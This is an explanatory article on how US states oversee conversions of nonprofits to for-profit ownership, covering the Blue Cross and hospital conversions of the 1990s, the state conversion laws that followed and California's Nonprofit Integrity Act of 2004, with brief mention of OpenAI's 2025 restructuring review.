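# State oversight of nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions, from Blue Cross to OpenAI

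## What a conversion is and who protects a charity's assets

A nonprofit-to-for-profit conversion is a transaction that moves a nonprofit's business or assets into for-profit ownership. In the United States, these transactions are supervised mainly by the states. This oversight drew wide attention in the 1990s, when a number of Blue Cross plans (nonprofit health insurers that mostly operated state by state) became for-profit companies or were sold to them, and for-profit chains bought nonprofit hospitals. State officials then had to determine what the new owners owed the public. The question arose again in 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring of OpenAI, an AI developer founded as a nonprofit.

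A nonprofit can make money, and many do, but it cannot pay out its profits or assets to the people who control it, beyond reasonable pay for their work. It has no shareholders, so nobody can sell it and keep the proceeds. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose named in its founding documents. These charitable assets include its going business, its brand and any rights it holds to control other organisations, so they may be worth far more than the cash and buildings on its balance sheet. The government does not own these assets. Brody, writing on charity law in the *Indiana Law Journal*, points out that a charity serves the class of people its founders, funders and board have chosen, which is often not the general public.

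A nonprofit's duty to use its assets for a stated purpose comes from state law on trusts and nonprofit corporations, not from its tax exemption, which is a concession under tax law that lawmakers can withdraw. A nonprofit can therefore start paying income tax and still hold all its assets for charity. *Conversion of Nonprofit Organizations* (2008), an IRS paper with no official force, notes that attorneys general routinely enforce this duty against organisations that federal tax law would not class as charities.

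### The charitable trust doctrine and cy pres

Under the charitable trust doctrine, assets given to or built up by a charity must stay devoted to its stated purpose. The doctrine grew out of trusts, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, and courts ordinarily apply the same principles to charitable corporations. If a charity wants to become a business run for private gain, the attorney general can insist that it hand over its assets, or their value, to a body that will use them for the same or a similar purpose. In the IRS's view, the converting organisation gets no tax deduction when it pays, because it held the assets only as a trustee and gives up nothing of its own.

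Judge Posner (2010), in *Wellpoint, Inc. v. Commissioner*, reached a similar result by different reasoning. In the 1990s the insurer Anthem, which later became WellPoint, acquired Blue Cross plans in Connecticut, Kentucky and Ohio. The attorneys general of the three states sued, alleging that the company was using charitable assets to make profits, and the company settled for about $113.8 million. It then tried to deduct the money as an ordinary business expense. Posner reasoned that a trustee has title to the property, but the beneficiaries are the real owners because the income and other benefits belong to them. The court refused the deduction because the states were trying to take away WellPoint's right to use the assets for profit, which made the settlement a cost of keeping a capital asset. The states' case was about who owned the assets, and they had not claimed that premiums rose or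 that coverage got worse.

Cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", lets courts redirect charitable assets to the nearest workable purpose when a charity can no longer serve its original one. Posner gives the example of a trust that the Earl of Craven set up after the London plague of 1665 and 1666 to maintain a pest house and a burial ground for victims. Long after the plague ended, an English court let the trust spend some of its money on patients with other contagious diseases, though Posner says it would not have allowed spending on a shelter for homeless cats.

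Attorneys general have often invoked cy pres against converting insurers. Posner thought this was a mistake, because providing health insurance had not become impossible; a company was now doing it for profit, "as if the assets had been stolen." The doctrine fits better once a sale is complete. A charity that has sold its hospital no longer has one to run, so the proceeds need a new use close to the old one. Schramm's *Blue Cross Conversion* (2001), a study for the Abell Foundation of Maryland's Blue Cross plan, describes attorneys general using state cy pres statutes to steer hospital sale proceeds into foundations.

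### Directors' duties and the attorney general

The directors of a nonprofit decide whether to convert it, and in making that decision they owe it a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate as a sensible person would in their position. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own.

A conversion strains the duty of loyalty because the managers who recommend it may profit from it. *Public to Private Hospital Conversions*, a 1997 law firm note in Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, observed that administrators can receive stock options at a for-profit hospital but not at a nonprofit one. In 2000 the chief executive of WellPoint Health Networks, the company that Blue Cross of California had created, held unexercised options worth $64.6 million, according to Schramm. The duty of care applies mostly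 to the price. Trustees who sell a hospital must get as much for it as they can, but there are no shareholders to complain if they sell it for too little.

Unlike a business, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors over a bad sale. Its customers' contracts cover only the service they paid for. Its donors have usually given up their money permanently, and its beneficiaries are an open-ended group in which hardly anyone has enough at stake to go to court. State law therefore gives the job of protecting a charity's assets to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who represents the public as the beneficiary of charities. Lawyers call this role *parens patriae*, and Brody traces it to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country.

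How well state oversight works depends on whether regulators notice a conversion. The magazine Governing reported that every state protects charitable assets through common law, in Ohio's case since 1852, but that regulators in much of the country were slow to react when Blue Cross plans began to convert. Departments of the same state could also pursue conflicting goals.

### The forms a conversion takes

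Gray (2003), as editor of the health policy journal *The Milbank Quarterly*, put the number of states with Blue Cross conversions at more than a dozen, some by sale and some by corporate restructuring. Lawyers have used at least five forms:

- Change of legal form: Blue Cross of Georgia turned from a nonprofit into a publicly traded company in 1996.
- Sale: Anthem bought the Colorado plan in 1999.
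- Merger: the members of Anthem and of the Kentucky plan, both by then mutual insurers (companies that belong to their policyholders), voted to combine.
- Joint venture: the Texas plan held interests in for-profit health plans that it ran with partners.
- Transfer to a subsidiary: Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993.

Joint ventures and transfers to subsidiaries are the hardest conversions to recognise because the nonprofit continues to exist. The IRS paper describes health plans that designed such deals to achieve the effect of a conversion while still looking like nonprofits. State regulators sometimes approved these deals without asking for payment, and the state sought the money years later.

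A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Because a PBC can pay its profits to shareholders, moving a nonprofit's business into one still raises the question of what happens to the charitable assets. OpenAI's business took this form in 2025.

### How Blue Cross plans became taxable and then convertible

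Blue Cross started as a way to get hospital bills paid. In 1929 Baylor University's hospital in Dallas had empty beds and patients who couldn't pay, so it offered the city's teachers 21 days of care for $6 a year. More than 1,300 signed up at first, according to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield*, a history written to argue that the plans were charities. Within five years the scheme covered more than 23,000 people. Hospitals elsewhere copied it, and the American Hospital Association drafted a model law for a special class of nonprofit hospital plans that would be "charitable and benevolent" and exempt from general insurance law. About half the states had passed enabling laws by the end of the 1930s. Blue Shield plans, which covered doctors' fees, developed over the same period.

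In return, the plans charged every subscriber the same premium regardless of health, which commercial insurers did not do. Under this practice, called community rating, the healthy subsidised the sick. The advantages the plans received varied by state. Maryland's plan, which fifteen hospitals founded in 1937, paid no state income tax or premium tax; Schramm valued the premium tax exemption alone at about $13 million in 2000. The state also let the plan pay hospitals less than other insurers did, as a reward for covering people who could not get insurance elsewhere. Schramm put that subsidy at $31 million, over and above what the coverage cost.

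The federal government exempted the plans from income tax as "social welfare" organisations, a category separate from charities proper. By the 1980s commercial insurers were calling this unfair competition, and Congress asked its audit agency, GAO, to compare the two. For *Comparing Blue Cross and Blue Shield Plans With Commercial Insurers* (1986), GAO asked five commercial insurers whether they would have covered 129 high-risk people whom Blue plans in six places had accepted. For 67% of them, at least one insurer would have offered coverage, though often at a higher premium or with the illness excluded. The plans had also given up community rating for their large groups, which were most of their business. But 29 of the 77 plans had periods in which they accepted individuals regardless of health, and no commercial insurer did. The auditors saw more similarities than differences, though they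 could not project their results to the whole country.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended Blue Cross plans' full tax exemption from the start of 1987. Congress denied exempt status to organisations for which commercial-type insurance was a substantial activity. It taxed Blue Cross plans as stock insurance companies but gave them a special deduction. Consumer Reports calculated that the Texas plan paid $23.9 million less federal tax from 1987 to 1996 than it would have without the deduction. A plan could lose this concession by converting. In one case, the IRS ruled that a plan forfeited the benefits for the whole year in which it issued stock as a for-profit company.

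The plans remained nonprofits under state law even though they were taxed. The national Blue Cross Blue Shield Association licensed its names and symbols only to nonprofits, so a plan that converted would have lost its brand. In June 1994, amid controversy over the subsidiary that Blue Cross of California had set up, the association voted to admit for-profit licensees. The number of independent Blue plans dropped from 67 in 1995 to 41 in 2003.

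### Whether a plan funded by premiums was ever a charity

Once plans could convert, some denied that they had any charitable assets to hand over. The dispute was argued most fully in Texas, where the attorney general sued to stop the state's plan from merging with its Illinois counterpart. Under a partial settlement, the merger went ahead in 1998, and the merged company agreed to pay $350 million plus interest to charity if the courts held that the Texas plan was a charity.

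The attorney general argued from the plan's origins that a corporation created as a charity stays one, however commercial it later becomes. The 1939 Texas law allowed people to form "charitable, benevolent and nonprofit" corporations to provide hospital care. Legislators passed it at the end of the Depression to help people who might otherwise have become a burden on taxpayers. The plan's own articles described it as a corporation "of charity and benevolence."

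In 2003 the Texas Court of Appeals, in *Abbott v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas, Inc.*, rejected this. The judges gave more weight to the clause in the articles stating that the plan's purpose was to provide hospital care to its members. A public charity has to benefit the public, and a body that serves only those who pay does not become one because its papers contain the word "charity." The judges also considered how the plan had operated. It had never received a donation, all its reserves came from premiums, fees and investments, and on the available records it had always priced its policies to make a profit. Its own charitable giving never exceeded about 0.07% of revenue in any year from 1977 to 1996.

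A Wisconsin court had reasoned similarly two years earlier. As the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001) reported, the judges found no evidence that charitable gifts had created or maintained the state's plan, and held that cy pres did not bar its conversion. Even so, the stock representing the plan's value went to a foundation.

The reply to both courts is that the public can fund an organization without donating to it. In a survey of 39 early plans cited by Consumer Reports, hospitals, nearly all of them nonprofit, had provided the starting capital for 22, and community funds or foundations for another six. Schramm adds that the plans received decades of tax relief and hospital discounts because they insured people nobody else would. The industry's national association also told congressional auditors in 1986 that its members were "nonprofit community service organizations," and the IRS paper treats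 later denials as inconsistent with that statement.

The Texas ruling is persuasive on its facts, but the attorney general had agreed to most of those facts beforehand and did not challenge the trial judge's findings on appeal. The judge also found that the Texas plan had no exemption from state sales, premium or property taxes. Maryland's plan had been the state's insurer of last resort and received large privileges in exchange, so the case for treating its assets as charitable is much stronger. The Anthem suits don't settle the general question either. Posner described the assets of those three plans as held in a charitable trust, but the company had paid before any court ruled on the states' claims.

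Some plans argued, as a fallback, that even if they had once been charities, they had stopped being charities at some earlier date, typically when they lost a tax exemption. On that view, they owed only the surplus they had saved by then, which was usually much less than the business was worth when it converted.

### The reviewer's tasks

For an attorney general or insurance commissioner, then, the work runs roughly in this order:

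1. Keep track of what the charity owns and what its purpose is, before anyone proposes a deal.
2. Decide whether a proposed restructuring is a conversion that needs review, and who else may challenge it.
3. Examine how the directors reached their decision and whether any of them stood to gain.
4. Value what the charity is giving up.
5. Make sure that value reaches a charity able to carry on the purpose, often a new foundation.
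6. Approve the deal, refuse it or attach conditions.
7. Check after closing that the company and the foundation keep to the terms.

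## How Blue Cross of California and the hospital sales led to state laws

State legislators wrote most of the detailed rules for these tasks from the mid-1990s on, after two kinds of deals exposed gaps in the older law. Blue Cross of California, the state's largest health insurer, moved nearly all its business into a for-profit company and at first owed charity nothing for it. Elsewhere, for-profit chains bought nonprofit hospitals in private negotiations, and patients often knew nothing about the price or terms.

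### Blue Cross of California moves its business into WellPoint

California already required nonprofit health plans that became for-profit to give their full value to charity over time, and by 1993 about 25 companies in the state had converted and set up foundations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity*. A year earlier, Health Net, a health maintenance organisation (HMO), had agreed to pay $300 million over 15 years to a new foundation.

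Blue Cross of California wanted to raise money from investors, but as a for-profit it would have lost the Blue Cross name. In August 1992 it took a proposal to the Department of Corporations, the state agency that regulated HMOs. A new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, would take over the profitable health plans and sell a minority of its shares to the public. Blue Cross would stay nonprofit and keep control of WellPoint.

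Most of Blue Cross's business went to the subsidiary, WellPoint. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992) reported from securities filings that WellPoint would have 2.1 million members and about $2 billion a year in revenue. The parent kept about 300,000 members and a federal contract to process Medicare claims, which earned it little. Each of the parent's 80 million shares carried ten votes, so Blue Cross would have about 98% of the votes in WellPoint. The department obtained one concession when Blue Cross dropped a stock option plan for its managers after talks with officials.

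Blue Cross called the plan a "restructuring". It argued that state law applied only when an entire nonprofit became a business, according to a 1996 account in The American Prospect by a co-director of Consumers Union's west coast office. The old nonprofit would still exist and own most of the new company, so by this reasoning it had not converted. The department accepted this argument and asked for no payment to charity.

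Accounts differ on when regulators approved the plan. The American Prospect dates the approval to December 1992, while a company history, *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, puts it in January 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *State OKs For-Profit Blue Cross Subsidiary* reported in early January that regulators had approved the plan the week before, so the decision fell around New Year. The shares went on sale in late January, although some reports say February. Reports also differ on the amount raised. The Wall Street Journal's headline on 28 January gave $476 million, and the Los Angeles Times later gave $517 million for 19.6% of the company. The larger figure probably includes extra shares that the underwriters sold after the initial offering.

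### From $100 million to $3.2 billion

The legislature took up the matter in April 1993. Phillip Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, sponsored a bill that would have made Blue Cross pay retroactively. The California Medical Association thought $500 million would be fair. Isenberg's aide Gene Erbin wanted "a reasonable percentage of $2.6 billion", which he said was WellPoint's stock market value.

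That summer Blue Cross agreed to pay $5 million a year for 20 years to health programmes, including ones that covered the uninsured. In return, legislators agreed to drop the retroactive part of the bill. The Los Angeles Times' report of the deal makes clear that the total was $100 million, although the company history describes a lump sum of that amount plus annual gifts. State senator Frank Hill, who helped negotiate the deal, said that what Blue Cross had done was legal but "just wasn't right."

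The payments were tiny compared with what Blue Cross owned. WellPoint's shares closed at $27.875 on the day of the agreement, which made Blue Cross's 80 million shares worth about $2.2 billion. A payment of $5 million a year would have been less than a quarter of one percent of that value.

Gary Mendoza, who became corporations commissioner in August 1993, objected on this ground. He asked Blue Cross for a plan to meet its charitable duties, and in December he told the company that its deal with the legislators was not enough. In April 1994 he demanded at least $100 million for charity that year and at least 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint stock for a new foundation. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994) quoted from his letter to the directors, in which he doubted that any shareholder would accept the return they were proposing. He also warned that his department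 had begun preparing an enforcement action.

Blue Cross answered that no statute entitled him to the stock. On 12 May it nevertheless offered 12 million shares, 15% of its holding and then worth $363 million, plus $25 million in cash that year. This was in addition to the original $100 million.

The deadlock ended in June 1994, when the national association changed its rules so that Blue Cross could convert outright and keep its name. In September, Blue Cross proposed to give all its assets to charity and convert. The remaining disputes were over how much WellPoint was worth and who would run the new foundations. Mendoza hired an investment bank to advise him. In March 1995, he told the Los Angeles Times that "the people of California own 80% of WellPoint" and that he would not automatically approve any deal for the company (*Merger Talks Point Up Role of Bureaucrat*, 1995).

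He approved a conversion plan on 8 September 1995, but the plan was part of a merger between WellPoint and Health Systems International, Health Net's parent. The two chief executives quarrelled over who would hold power in the combined company, and the merger collapsed on 14 December. That left no source for the charities' $3.3 billion, the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off* reported. Health officials in Los Angeles County had been counting on some of that money. Mendoza said that Blue Cross still owed it and asked for another proposal. Isenberg urged him and the attorney general to sue for the full amount if they had to.

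In February 1996 WellPoint filed a plan that did not require a merger partner. Its shareholders approved the plan in May, and the deal closed on the 20th.

WellPoint, a subsidiary of Blue Cross of California, ended up owning its former parent. According to a letter to the Federal Election Commission from a WellPoint lawyer (Sivesind, 2000), Blue Cross transferred its remaining 80% of WellPoint to the California HealthCare Foundation and then became a wholly owned subsidiary of WellPoint. Press accounts don't always make this clear. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) called the deal a merger in which WellPoint gained the Blue Cross of California name and about 310,000 members, and Governing later wrote as if WellPoint had been the nonprofit all along. The California HealthCare Foundation shared the proceeds with a second new charity, the California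 Endowment. Together they received cash and stock that Community Catalyst, a consumer health group in Boston, valued at over $3.2 billion in *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004). Press estimates ranged from $3 billion to $3.3 billion.

WellPoint's general counsel told Governing that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance. That explains only part of the increase, because the Blue Cross stake was already worth about $2.2 billion when legislators settled for $100 million. Governing gave more weight to the law, which favoured Mendoza, and to the company's political mistakes. The company had insulted a leading legislator, and it had annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance purchasing pool he was promoting.

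In 1995 California passed a law on health plan conversions modelled on the Blue Cross terms. Georgia also passed a conversion law that year, but it made conversion easier for the state's Blue Cross plan, which then argued successfully that it owed the public nothing. Nine consumer groups went to court and won a settlement worth $70 million, according to Governing.

### Hospital sales behind closed doors

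Hospitals converted for much the same reasons as the insurers. Managed care plans were bargaining hard, and hospitals wanted capital to build networks and information systems. GAO's *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997) cited national surveys in which 192 of more than 5,000 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit between 1990 and 1996, including over 60 in 1996. The American Prospect counted far more, reporting that 176 nonprofit hospitals merged with or sold to for-profit businesses in 1994. The survey figures cover seven years and seem more reliable.

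Columbia/HCA, the largest for-profit chain, was the most active buyer. By February 1996 it ran 343 hospitals, and it reported 50 purchases, joint ventures and leases of nonprofit hospitals between 1994 and 1996. Its rivals Quorum and Tenet reported 12 and 10 such deals, respectively, since 1990. In 1994 Columbia/HCA had said it might acquire as many as 500 more hospitals within a few years.

Two members of Congress asked GAO to study how these deals worked. Between October 1996 and November 1997, its auditors examined 14 conversions from 1993 to 1996 in Alabama, California, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia. Eleven were sales and three were joint ventures. The auditors hand-picked the cases from lists the three chains supplied, so the results are not nationally representative. Purchase prices ranged from about $16 million to $212 million.

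Most buyers and sellers cited confidentiality agreements and refused to give GAO complete contracts, appraisals or proof of proceeds. Six hospitals would not disclose their appraised values. GAO made no finding on whether any of the 14 hospitals had sold at fair market value. Nine hospitals had held no public hearing or forum before converting, and about half had received only one bid.

Two outside reviewers told GAO that public participation could lower a hospital's sale price or expose trade secrets, and one thought that review by the attorney general, with an independent valuation, would protect the public better. This is a fair argument against publishing every bid as it arrives, but such a review can't happen in a state where the attorney general doesn't learn of the sale.

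Twelve of the 14 hospitals had negotiated promises from the buyer, such as to keep providing charity care or running the emergency room. Nearly all of these hospitals relied on the new hospital's own board to enforce the promises, although that board was also responsible for profits.

The summary of GAO's report gives net proceeds of about $950 million, but the amounts listed for each hospital add up to $931 million, with one hospital not reporting. Even the lower figure overstates what the sales produced, because it includes money the charities already had. The Arlington Hospital's foundation in Virginia reported $130 million, of which only $8 million came from its deal with Columbia/HCA. The sale of The Retreat Hospital, also in Virginia, left nothing after debts were paid, and the $25 million listed for it came from the old hospital foundation. Officials backed up their figures with documents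 in only five cases.

The proceeds from 12 of the 14 deals went to foundations. Those from the other two went to Tulane University and the city of Jacksonville, Alabama, which built a high school with some of the money. Most of the foundations worked mainly on health, though one in Tennessee paid for an aerospace programme and an arts and technology centre.

Joint ventures posed a further problem. The charity usually took cash for 80% of the hospital's value and kept a 20% interest in the new business. The foundation at Hilton Head in South Carolina later gave up its 20%, partly because it could not collect its share of the profits. In all three joint ventures, members of the charity's board also sat on the board of the for-profit hospital.

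Attorneys general in five states reviewed nine of the 14 deals, and some of these reviews affected how the sale proceeds were used. Tennessee's attorney general stopped a new foundation, funded by the sale of a Columbia/HCA hospital, from buying a nuclear laboratory for that hospital. California's attorney general found that Good Samaritan Health System had sold at a fair price, then negotiated until the proceeds were committed to care for poor patients in Santa Clara County and to existing community health programmes. Virginia's office said it had reviewed three deals but would not tell GAO what it had examined or found. Louisiana's attorney general had no authority over the two conversions there.

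### Legislatures respond

None of the six states had a hospital conversion statute when these deals closed. California passed one, Assembly Bill 3101, in 1996, and it took effect in January 1997. Under the law, a nonprofit health facility must notify the attorney general and get written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control over them. The attorney general must hold at least one public hearing and can bill the parties for the cost of the review. Directors who negotiate a conversion may not take pay from the buyer. Nebraska passed its own law at about the same time.

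In March 1997 the national association of attorneys general asked other legislatures to pass similar laws. Its resolution called for advance notice to officials and the public, an independent valuation, a ban on excessive pay for insiders, and use of the proceeds in line with the charity's purpose. According to *Attys General weigh in on conversions* (1997), the resolution drew on an Ohio bill that would let the attorney general block a nonprofit insurer or hospital from selling more than 20% of its assets to a for-profit firm. The bill's supporters said Ohio needed it because the state kept the details of conversions confidential.

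Counts of the new laws depend on which laws are included. In August 1997, California Healthline's *FOR-PROFIT HOSPITAL CONVERSIONS* found them in eleven states and the District of Columbia: California, Georgia, Indiana, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New York, Rhode Island, Texas, Washington and West Virginia. For the same month, GAO counted 24 states and the District. GAO's broader list included laws on insurers and a 1990 Illinois law on county hospitals, but omitted Massachusetts, New York and West Virginia. Only 15 of GAO's 24 states required all three main safeguards: advance notice, official approval, and public disclosure or a hearing.

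The laws also differed in who decided and how quickly. GAO's summaries show the range as of 1997:

| State | Who reviews the deal | Time allowed | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | 60 days, plus 45 if more information is needed | Consent must be in writing |
| Connecticut | Attorney general and health care access commissioner | 120 days for the attorney general | No approval if anyone has manipulated the price to lower the assets' value |
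| Louisiana | Attorney general | 60 days | To stop a deal, the attorney general must seek an injunction |
| Nebraska | Health department, and the attorney general if that office chooses | 60 days | If the attorney general does not decide in time, the deal counts as approved |
| Rhode Island | Attorney general, then health department | 120 days for the attorney general | A judge appoints the foundation's first board |
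| South Dakota | Nobody | None | The nonprofit files a form within 60 days after the deal |

Isenberg, by then a lawyer in private practice, gave later figures in a talk, *Monitoring Conversions Of Non-Profit Health Plans and Hospitals to For-Profit Status*. A 1998 study of 14 states' laws found that all 14 required notice to the state and 12 required a public hearing, but only 10 required approval by a state agency or the attorney general. In the other four, officials would be told of a deal but had no statutory power to block it. By December 1996, the country had 81 conversion foundations, with combined endowments of $9.3 billion.

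By October 2003, twenty-eight states had a conversion law covering nonprofit hospitals, insurers or both, according to Community Catalyst's *A Conversion Model Act* (2003).

### What a conversion statute contains

Community Catalyst and Consumers Union had drafted a model act by 1997 for legislatures to copy, and Community Catalyst's 2003 version added provisions from newer state laws. It is an advocates' draft and stricter than many of the statutes that states passed, so it serves best as a list of everything such a law can include:

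- Coverage: The act applies to nonprofit hospitals, HMOs and health insurers. It reaches any sale, lease, merger, joint venture or transfer of control that involves 10% or more of the assets, and changes of control made in steps over five years count together.
- Consent: The parties need the attorney general's written consent before they convert. The attorney general has 90 days to decide and can take 60 more, but the period starts only once the filing is complete. For insurers, the insurance commissioner takes part in the review.
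- Application: The nonprofit must prove that a majority of its board voted for the deal and that every director received the act, the application and the charity's mission. It must also hand over board minutes, appraisals, conflict-of-interest forms and a business plan with five-year profit goals.
- Publicity: Anyone can read the filings free of charge, including online. The attorney general holds a first hearing within 45 days of the notice and another after the outside experts have reported.
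- Intervention: Policyholders, consumer groups and community representatives can join the case as parties, demand documents and cross-examine witnesses.
- Valuation: The nonprofit obtains an independent valuation, and the attorney general normally commissions a second one at the parties' expense.
- Proceeds: The full value goes to a charity that is independent of the buyer. Officers, directors and staff of the old nonprofit cannot run it.
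- Health care: The attorney general commissions a study of how the deal will affect access to care, and obtains a legally enforceable commitment from the buyer before approving it.
- Monitoring: If the regulator thinks it necessary, the buyer pays for an independent monitor for three years.
- Penalties: A conversion that breaks the act is void, and each director and chief financial officer involved faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.
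- Appeal: Anyone who testified or sent in written comments can challenge the decision in court.

Blue Cross of California's argument would fail under the definition of a conversion, because a nonprofit that moved most of its business into a subsidiary would need consent even if it survived as a legal entity and kept most of the shares.

The attorneys general's resolution was narrower than the model act. It dealt with notice, price, insiders' pay, the use of the proceeds and the cost of the review, which are the traditional concerns of charity law. It did not address whether patients would still get care, and it gave the attorney general no deadline or subpoena power. The advocates who drafted the model act wanted the state to judge the new owner's conduct as well as the sale.

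### States that used general charity law instead

Conversion statutes mostly cover hospitals and health insurers, so general charity law still governs most other nonprofits. It also governed many of the health care cases. Attorneys general reviewed nine of the hospital deals in GAO's sample. Six came under the nonprofit corporation laws of Alabama, California, South Carolina and Tennessee, which required the seller to notify the attorney general. Virginia reviewed the other three under common law.

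Some states recovered large sums this way after allowing a deal. Missouri let the Blue Cross plan in St. Louis put about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, much as California had. When regulators later tried to recover the charitable assets, the plan sued them and lost. The settlement gave a new foundation stock that Governing valued at about $400 million. In Connecticut, the attorney general stepped aside because Blue Cross had helped his office in its tobacco litigation. A law firm acting as special attorney general sued Anthem for the state, and in 1999 Anthem agreed to pay about $41 million to a foundation.

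General law gave Nevada little protection. Its regulators did not appraise the state's Blue Cross plan before Colorado's Blue Cross plan took it over in 1996. When the Colorado plan later converted, Nevada had no claim on the proceeds and received only $1.5 million, for a children's health foundation.

General law can also leave unclear whether the public has any claim. North Carolina's existing rule required only that a Blue Cross conversion be equitable to policyholders. In January 1998, a commission set up by the General Assembly heard that Blue Cross also appeared to be exempt from the state's nonprofit corporation law. Blue Cross had been lobbying for a bill that would let it convert without paying the state anything. After public health groups drew attention to the bill, legislators put conversions on hold while the commission studied the question, then passed a law that required Blue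 Cross to give its full value to a health foundation if it converted.

Delaware had no conversion statute in 1996, when New Jersey's Blue Cross plan offered $5 million for a subsidiary that held all of the Delaware plan's business operations. Delaware's insurance department halted the deal a month before closing because it suspected that the price was too low, and the two plans abandoned it in April 1997. In January 2002, CareFirst, which owned the Maryland plan and had the Delaware plan in its group, applied to convert. The governor and the attorney general each responded by proposing a conversion law, but neither bill passed that year. Supporters filed a new bill in 2003, which was still pending in March 2004.

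## Routine supervision and California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004

Before anyone proposes a conversion, a state knows little about a charity beyond what it reports. California's reporting rules are in the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers charitable corporations, trustees and others who hold or solicit property for charity. The Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 amended that law to add rules on audits, executive pay and fundraising.

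### What the state sees in an ordinary year

A charity must register with California's attorney general within 30 days of first receiving money or other property. Before the 2004 amendments, the limit was six months, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*. The charity then files regular financial reports with the attorney general's registry. In March 2004 the registry listed 89,084 charities, and anyone could read their financial statements online. These were unedited copies of the charities' filings, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Releases Nonprofit Fundraising Report Showing Lackluster Yield for Charities* (2004).

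Out-of-state charities must also register if they hold property or do business in California. Adler & Colvin's *California’s Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004*, a law firm's outline, counts keeping an office in the state or soliciting donations there by mail as doing business. This rule later helped give California jurisdiction over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation. Hospitals, schools, universities, cemeteries and religious organisations are exempt. A nonprofit hospital therefore need not report to the registry in an ordinary year, and the attorney general may first learn of a sale from the notice that the 1996 conversion statute requires.

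In February 2026, Brian Armstrong, a supervising deputy attorney general, told legislators that established charities still filed with the registry on paper, by mail, and that staff could not process late filings as quickly as they wanted (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). State regulations bar a charity from operating or soliciting while its registration is delinquent. But in July 2025 the registry paused marking charities as delinquent until all of them could file online, which Armstrong expected to happen in summer 2026. During the pause, a charity could miss its reports and still appear in good standing.

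The state also relies on organisations to register on their own initiative. Flipcause, an Oakland company that collected online donations for charities across the country, had not registered. It stopped passing the money on, and by Armstrong's account it owed about $29 million to some 3,200 charities. The attorney general issued a cease-and-desist order before Flipcause filed for bankruptcy.

Financial reports cover a year that has already ended, so states have separate rules on advance notice of large transfers. The Urban Institute's *Notice, Oversight or Filing of Hospital Conversions*, a compilation of state laws, includes the Massachusetts rule that a public charity must notify the attorney general at least 30 days before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets, if the deal would materially change what it does. Hospitals and HMOs must give 90 days' notice before a business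 takes over even a "substantial amount" of their assets. But under the 30-day rule, an officer of the charity can sign a certificate stating that the deal needed no notice, and the certificate settles the question in favour of any buyer who relies on it. California's general nonprofit corporation law also has a notice rule.

### What the Act requires

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the Nonprofit Integrity Act, SB 1262, in September 2004, and it took effect on 1 January 2005. Its strictest requirements apply to charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a fiscal year. Government grants do not count towards the threshold if the charity must account for how it used them, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act* (2004). The attorney general interprets gross revenue as the total revenue on a charity's federal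 tax return. That figure includes gifts, business income and investment gains but not assets, so most grantmaking foundations with $50 million in assets would fall below the threshold, as Adler & Colvin note.

A charity above the threshold must hire an independent certified public accountant to audit its annual financial statements. An accounting firm that also does other work for the charity must follow the federal government's standards for auditor independence. The charity must make the audited statements public within nine months of the end of its fiscal year, and it cannot get an extension. Registered charities below the threshold that have audited statements must also make them public. The auditor's management letter, which typically points out weaknesses in financial controls, can stay private.

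Charitable corporations above the threshold also need an audit committee. The committee advises the board on hiring and firing the auditor, meets the auditor to check that the charity's finances are in order, and decides whether to accept the audit. Staff, the chief executive and the treasurer cannot sit on it. Silk and Fei (2005), in *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004*, write that anyone with a material financial interest in a business that deals with the charity is also barred. Members of the finance committee must make up less than half of the audit committee and cannot chair it. People from outside the board may serve, and the committee can have just one member.

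The rules on pay apply to charities of every size, including those that do not have to register. The board or one of its committees must approve the pay and benefits of the chief executive and the chief financial officer and find them "just and reasonable". It must do this when it hires either officer, renews their term or changes their pay, unless nearly all staff get the same change. Boards usually meet the test by comparing salaries at similar organisations. The rule does not cover other employees, even if they earn more.

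The fundraising rules are much longer. A charity that hires a commercial fundraiser needs a written contract for each campaign that states either the fundraiser's fee or the share of donations the charity will receive. The fundraiser must notify the registry at least ten days before the campaign starts, except after disasters. Within five working days of receiving a donation, it must deliver the money to the charity or deposit it in an account only the charity can withdraw from. The charity can cancel the contract free of charge in the first ten days, and later if the fundraiser misleads donors. The Act also bans twelve practices, such as misrepresenting who will benefit from a gift.

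### Where the Act came from

The evidence suggests that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and abuses by professional fundraisers led California to pass the Act. Sarbanes-Oxley had tightened financial controls at publicly traded companies after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The Blue Cross and hospital deals do not appear to have been a cause, although California had passed its conversion laws less than a decade earlier.

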